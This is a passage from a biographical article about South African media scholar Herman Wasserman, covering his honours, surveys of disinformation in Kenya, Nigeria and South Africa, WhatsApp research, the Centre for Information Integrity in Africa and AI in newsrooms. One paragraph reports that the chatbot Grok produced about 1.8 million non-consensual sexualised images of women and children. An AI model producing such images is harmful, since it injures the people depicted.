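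Wasserman had already answered part of this objection. In *UCT’s highly rated professor of media studies honoured by Humboldt Foundation* (2017), a University of Cape Town press release about a German award, he said that scholars who wanted to "decolonise" media research needed international networks and had to develop theory that could "speak back to" the North. He added, "This cannot be achieved through parochialism or isolationism." He therefore expects new theory to develop through argument with existing theory, and does not want African scholars to throw out Northern theory or withdraw into a separate discipline.

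According to a University of Cape Town release, Wasserman mentored younger researchers through the International Communication Association's regional meetings, which took place in Nairobi in 2016 and were due to move to Kampala in 2017. As head of a section of the International Association for Media and Communication Research, he also set up a prize for the best paper on African journalism.

The objection about results is harder to answer. His reply does not explain why decades of debate have produced so little theory, and an editor can publish only what people have had the time and money to write. The two programmes need not compete as much as the objection implies, since a new theory also needs readers. But if funding is the main obstacle, better editorial policy will not remove it.

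### Prizes, fellowships and ratings

Germany's Alexander von Humboldt Foundation gave Wasserman the Georg Forster Research Award in 2017 (some profiles, including the Social Science Research Council's, misspell it "Foster"). The award recognises a researcher's whole career and comes with money and an invitation to do research in Germany. Wasserman said the foundation made at most six of these awards, across all disciplines. He planned to use the award to spend four months in Munich, working on the Worlds of Journalism Study, an international comparison of journalists, and on a book about media and conflict, presumably *The Ethics of Engagement*.

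In 2020 he became a Fellow of the ICA, the first person working at an African university to receive that title. The title mainly recognises "distinguished scholarly contributions" to the study of communication. Members nominate a candidate, a majority of the existing fellows must vote in favour, and the board must then approve. Wasserman called it a highlight of his career and joked to Bernardo that it gave him some reassurance that he had "not been a complete imposter".

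He also took the election as a sign that the discipline now valued scholarship from the Global South for its ideas, though one fellow is weak evidence of that. His election also shows how long the leading members of the association, which dates from 1950, took to choose anyone based in Africa. By 2022 he was also on its board.

*Media, Geopolitics, and Power* was named book of the year by the ICA's Global Communication and Social Change Division in 2019 and won the University of Cape Town (UCT) Book Award in 2020. UCT, his employer, had also given him its Excellence Award in 2018. His study of tabloids had earlier won the Rhodes book award and been named an "Outstanding Academic Title" by an association of American college and research libraries.

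His profiles give no year for several other honours, including the Fulbright fellowship that took him to Indiana, the Neva Prize for journalism theory from St Petersburg State University in Russia, and the Stals Prize for communication science and journalism from the Suid-Afrikaanse Akademie vir Wetenskap en Kuns. That academy, which promotes scholarship and the arts in Afrikaans, is separate from the Academy of Science of South Africa, the official national academy, whose members had elected him by July 2022.

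He also has a B1 rating from the National Research Foundation, the state agency that funds much of South Africa's academic research, according to Daily Maverick's author page. The foundation asks specialists in a researcher's field, many of them abroad, to judge the quality and impact of that person's recent work. An A goes to leading international scholars and a B to researchers with considerable international recognition. B1 is the highest rating below an A. Ratings expire, and the page is undated, so his current rating may be different.

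## Research on disinformation and views on AI

Wasserman came to disinformation through the question of trust, which he had already raised in his book on tabloids. After the 2016 American presidential election, when "fake news" became a common phrase around the world, he and Dani Madrid-Morales began asking how often people in African countries thought they were reading invented stories, and whether those people trusted the media less.

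### The survey in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa

In 2018 the two scholars surveyed 755 people online in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, and published their first results in The Conversation as *Study sheds light on scourge of fake news in Africa*. They reused questions that the Pew Research Center had asked in the United States in 2016, so they could compare the answers.

Almost half of the Kenyan respondents said they often came across political stories that they thought were completely made up. Only 1 to 3 per cent of respondents in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa had never seen one, compared with 12 per cent of Americans. Some 38 per cent of Kenyans, 35 per cent of South Africans and 28 per cent of Nigerians had shared a story that turned out to be made up, compared with 16 per cent of Americans. About a quarter of the Kenyans and Nigerians, and a fifth of the South Africans, had shared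 a story they knew to be false.

More than two-thirds of respondents in each country said the public had a lot or a great deal of responsibility for stopping false news. Social media companies came next and governments last. Nigerians trusted the media least, with average scores below 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. Kenyans and Nigerians trusted international media most, while South Africans trusted local media most. Respondents in every country trusted social media least.

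For a journal article in 2019, Wasserman and Madrid-Morales added a second wave of respondents, which brought the total to 1,847. In South Africa, they found a significant link between higher reported exposure to disinformation and lower trust in the media. Madrid-Morales, Wasserman and colleagues (2021) later reported in *Motivations for Sharing Misinformation* that the share who had knowingly passed on a made-up political story was now 29 per cent in Kenya, 25 per cent in South Africa and 18 per cent in Nigeria. This reversed the earlier order of Nigeria and South Africa, so the percentages for single countries are probably rough.

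The respondents were highly educated, and the two scholars warned that an online survey mostly reaches the urban middle class. The survey also measured what people believed they had seen, and someone who already distrusts a newspaper may call its accurate reports fake. The South African result therefore does not show that false news destroys trust, although the two scholars leaned towards that interpretation in 2018. Another weakness of the comparison with the United States is that people who answered in 2018 had heard much more about "fake news" than Pew's respondents had. Google searches for the term rose steeply between October 2016 and February 2017.

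Wasserman and Madrid-Morales concluded that teaching people to spot false stories would not be enough, and that media organisations also had to work at rebuilding their relationships with audiences. Wasserman had recommended something similar for years, which he called "listening".

### Why people share false stories

The survey had shown that people knowingly shared false stories, but not why. To find out, Madrid-Morales, Wasserman and six other researchers held 12 focus groups between August 2019 and January 2020 with 94 university students in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Zambia and Zimbabwe.

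The students gave two main reasons for sharing false information, civic duty and fun. On civic duty, earlier researchers in Kenya and Nigeria had explained that people who doubt a disaster warning may forward it anyway, because failing to warn others seems worse than spreading a false alarm. To explain the fun, the team pointed to a long tradition of political satire and jokes in African countries, which people used when the state or a small elite controlled the news. Students shared political falsehoods less evenly, and those who did mostly described themselves as politically engaged.

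These motives complicate the usual distinction between disinformation and misinformation. A party operative may invent a story to deceive voters, and thousands of people may then share it as a joke or to help others. A correction will have little effect on people who never cared whether the story was true.

Focus groups can reveal motives but are poor for measuring how common they are. All the participants were students, 69 per cent of them in the social sciences, and the moderators recruited them with help from their own classes. Wasserman and colleagues (Tully, Madrid-Morales et al., 2022) returned to the survey's question about responsibility in *Who is Responsible for Stopping the Spread of Misinformation*, this time with audiences in six countries.

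### What research centred on the North misses

*UCT's Herman Wasserman leads global study on disinformation* (Bernardo, 2021) reported in January 2021 that he would lead a study of disinformation across the Global South. The International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a Canadian public funder of research in developing countries, provided about R4.5 million. Wasserman worked with Research ICT Africa, InternetLab in Latin America, LIRNEasia in Asia and Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism in the Middle East and North Africa.

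The teams published a scoping study in April 2022, mapping the field before further research. They recorded who was working against false information and how, but did not measure how much of it there was or test which methods worked. According to the IDRC's *Resisting information disorder in the Global South*, they found that campaigners treated false information as part of wider social, political and economic problems, and increasingly combined work on it with work on free expression, internet access and media education. The IDRC then put C$1.15 million into a three-year follow-up on the causes of false information and the value of different responses.

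Wasserman and Madrid-Morales (2022) published *Disinformation in the Global South*, a collection of studies from Africa, Latin America, the Arab world and Asia. In a review, Zweig (2023) traced the rise of disinformation research largely to the 2016 American election and Britain's Brexit referendum. The editors begin the history of disinformation much earlier, because organised political lies, rumour and propaganda were part of life in many southern countries long before northern scholars became interested in them. The reviewer for Journalism Research News added that existing research tends to explain disinformation through the psychology of individuals.

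Wasserman gave the historical argument in more detail in *Disinformation in Africa*, a 2024 interview with Derome. Colonial authorities tightly controlled journalism, so people used rumour, popular music, humour and satire to undermine the official account. Many governments after independence also controlled the media. As a result, he said, people still mistrust "even legitimate and independent media".

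One South African conspiracy theory holds that Nelson Mandela died in 1985 and that an impostor negotiated the end of apartheid. Madrid-Morales, Wasserman and their colleagues cite the writer Will Shoki, who links the story to political disillusionment, since it offers a reason why the settlement turned out badly for the black majority. A purely psychological explanation would leave out this disillusionment. Fact-checkers can easily establish that Mandela died in 2013, but the correction will not improve the circumstances of the people who spread the story.

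Some of Wasserman's own language does not fit well with his historical argument. In a February 2021 University of Cape Town release, he called the "information disorder" a "large-scale contamination of the public sphere". The word "contamination" suggests that the public sphere used to be clean, which he denies in his historical argument. The Global South is also a very broad category for a scholar who insists on context. Even within Africa, as Derome points out, South Africa is well connected to the internet and Burkina Faso is not, and colonial rule left separate French-speaking and English-speaking networks of disinformation.

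### WhatsApp in the World

Many of the rumours that Wasserman studies now spread through WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service. In 2025 he and Sahana Udupa published *WhatsApp in the World*, a collection of studies about the service that is free to read online. WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so Meta cannot read them. It became popular in poorer countries partly because it uses little data, and several mobile operators let customers use it without paying for data.

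In *Lived Encryptions*, their introduction to the book, Udupa and Wasserman argue that the social effect of encryption depends on who uses the service, with whom and under what kind of government.

Encryption can protect people who speak out. Nigerians used WhatsApp to organise the #EndSARS protests against police brutality, and Russians turned to messaging services after their government blocked Facebook and Twitter. But encryption protects messages only while they are being sent. In the English-speaking regions of Cameroon, where separatists are fighting the state, officials at traffic checkpoints make passengers hand over their phones and then look through their messages.

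The same privacy also protects falsehood and hatred, because Meta cannot read messages to identify and remove them, and journalists often do not know which rumours to check. WhatsApp conversations have no algorithm like Facebook's that shows popular posts to strangers. People spread the material by forwarding it to groups of relatives, neighbours or fellow churchgoers, who trust it because they know the sender. In South Africa and Kenya, members of such groups leave doubtful messages unchallenged because correcting an elder would be rude. Political parties use these ties. Nigerian politicians set up groups for their supporters, and some women in Brazil's favelas switched their support to Jair Bolsonaro after messages in their church group called him a "man of God".

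The editors prefer the term "extreme speech" to "disinformation" or "hate speech" alone, partly because a message like that one cannot be fact-checked. Extreme speech strains the limits of truth, civility or both. One of their examples is Operation Dudula, a South African anti-immigrant movement. Members of its WhatsApp groups take care to share "accurate" information because they want to look respectable while they campaign to keep other Africans out.

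No one knows how much extreme speech WhatsApp carries. Facebook is more open, but researchers still could not check its claim that hate speech made up 0.05 to 0.06 per cent of what users saw in early 2021. Udupa and Wasserman recommend ethnography, in which researchers get to know a group and its habits over time. This can explain why a family does not correct a lie, but it cannot show how common such families are.

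### The Centre for Information Integrity in Africa

Stellenbosch University described CINIA as "newly established" in March 2025. Wasserman intended it as a hub for people working separately on the same problem. It held its first big event on 23 and 24 July 2025, according to Stellenbosch University's *A first of its kind Summit on Information Integrity* (2025). More than 40 fact-checkers, researchers, journalists and officials attended, and the Electoral Commission and Meta sent representatives.

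Around the beginning of September 2025, Stellenbosch University announced that the IDRC had awarded CINIA more than R20 million over three years, more than four times what it had given for the scoping study. The grant funds joint work by organisations in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East on disinformation, media literacy, online violence against women and generative AI. In the announcement, Wasserman said that researchers, journalists and activists were working in "isolated silos", making their efforts less likely to succeed.

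In the newsletter that introduced the project, Wasserman also presented an investigation of Visegrád 24, a Central European news aggregator. CINIA's researchers conducted it with the Polish journalist Tadeusz Michrowski and Murmur Intelligence, a group that analyses social media. They reported that the outlet had Polish state funding, benefited from American tax breaks and was helping to spread the false story of a "white genocide" in South Africa. They also found that it had ties to South African journalists and commentators.

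Finding out who pays for a story is useful, but it does not show how many people the story persuaded. Scott Timcke, a political economist at Research ICT Africa, made a similar point to Derome about pro-Russian videos in Africa. He has not yet seen evidence that highly partisan videos change people's beliefs, and thinks they mostly confirm what viewers already believe.

The IDRC project began in February 2026 with a five-day meeting of its partners, which Wasserman convened in Stellenbosch. Elon Musk's chatbot Grok had just produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women and children without consent in nine days, and Daily Maverick's *Harmscapes* (2026) reports that delegates discussed the incident at length. Jonathan Shock, who heads the University of Cape Town's AI Initiative, wanted AI systems independently tested for safety before companies could release them. Anja Kovacs, a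 researcher and consultant, said people should treat the images as large-scale sexual assault rather than as a breach of data privacy. Geci Karuri-Sebina of Wits University warned that retreating into fear would make people lose sight of what generative AI could do for them.

### The 2026 municipal elections

Before South Africa's municipal elections of 4 November 2026, Wasserman (2026) wrote in CINIA's newsletter that voters needed accurate information and a safe place for political discussion. CINIA joined two networks, the Partnership on Information Integrity in Elections, which combined work against disinformation with voter education, and the Local Elections Media Observatory, which monitored risks. It also planned monthly articles with *Daily Maverick*.

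One of these, an interview with the Electoral Commission that Daily Maverick (2026) published in May, cited survey figures showing that only 32 per cent of South Africans trusted the commission, and only 20 per cent in the province of KwaZulu-Natal. In August, CINIA's Janet Heard wrote about an alert from the South African Human Rights Commission, which called for safeguards for information integrity, arguing that people need reliable information to exercise their other rights.

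The day after the vote, the chief electoral officer, Sy Mamabolo, described growing attempts to discredit the process. ITWeb's *IEC tool flags misinformation spread on socials* (2026) reports that people had posted videos of election staff without context and claimed impropriety. The public reporting platform Real411 had registered 34 complaints, which also covered hate speech, incitement and harassment. Of these, 58.8 per cent involved X and 8.8 per cent, or three complaints, involved WhatsApp.

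Those three complaints are weak evidence that WhatsApp was free of disinformation. Strangers can see and report a post on X, but a false message in a family group reaches the authorities only if a relative reports it. It is just as hard to tell whether CINIA and its partners made a difference. Timcke had remarked that when nothing terrible happens, people wonder whether the effort to prevent it was necessary.

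### AI and regulation

Wasserman treats AI mainly as a problem for journalism and public information. On 10 March 2025 he gave a talk called "Deepfakes, Chatbots, and Disinformation: Why we should care about information integrity" to Stellenbosch alumni and guests. A deepfake is a realistic fake image, recording or video, usually made with AI. He described disinformation as a growing threat to democracies and proposed regulation, investigative journalism, media literacy and academic research as remedies. None of these remedies is specific to AI, and he had recommended media education and investigative journalism to Derome the year before.

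*Navigating risks and rewards*, a study of South African newsrooms by Allen, Wasserman and Mbekela published in April 2026, found that journalists were already using AI for research, transcription, translation, summaries and headlines. Most had little or no formal training, and most news organisations had no AI policy. Many reporters taught themselves to use the tools and checked the results by hand because they feared errors, which used up some of the time they had saved. The tools also worked poorly in isiZulu, isiXhosa and Sepedi, so they helped newsrooms that serve readers in those languages least.

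The three authors recommend training, clear editorial rules and tools suited to African languages. Wasserman said that journalists were approaching AI with "both curiosity and caution", but that without proper support "the risks may outweigh the benefits". At the launch in Johannesburg, he spoke about the need to train journalists. CINIA also worked on DW Akademie's *AI in the media Kenya and South Africa* (2026), a study of how media in the two countries cover AI. The study found that reporters often adopted the optimistic framing of the companies selling AI.

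He has said little about AI alignment or the risk of an AI catastrophe. He is a member of the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), an organisation of researchers who assess evidence about threats to public information. IPIE lists him under communications.

Regulation is the most disputed of Wasserman's four remedies, and he has raised the main objection himself. He told Derome that African governments too often use laws against "fake news" to muzzle the media or criminalize criticism, and that "the risk of abuse is very real" where free expression is fragile. Some governments go further and cut off the internet, as Benin's did during its April 2019 legislative election.

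Wasserman seems to think regulators should hold companies responsible and leave ordinary speakers alone. In the newsletter about the IDRC grant, he wrote that the partners would press the big technology platforms to take greater responsibility, and he has always paired legal measures with education and better journalism. This approach avoids jailing reporters for their articles. But a company that fears a fine may delete lawful criticism along with the lies, and the government that sets the fine may welcome the result. WhatsApp is harder to regulate because Meta would have to weaken its encryption to police what people write, and dissidents would lose the protection that Wasserman's book describes.

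South Africa's Electoral Commission announced a narrower rule for the November vote in *Electoral Commission introduces new Disinformation Code ahead of 2026 Local Government Elections* (2026). The code permits criticism, fair reporting, satire and parody to the extent that the law protects them. Timcke told Derome that strengthening institutions and teaching people about their rights would do more good than fighting to make social networks accountable.
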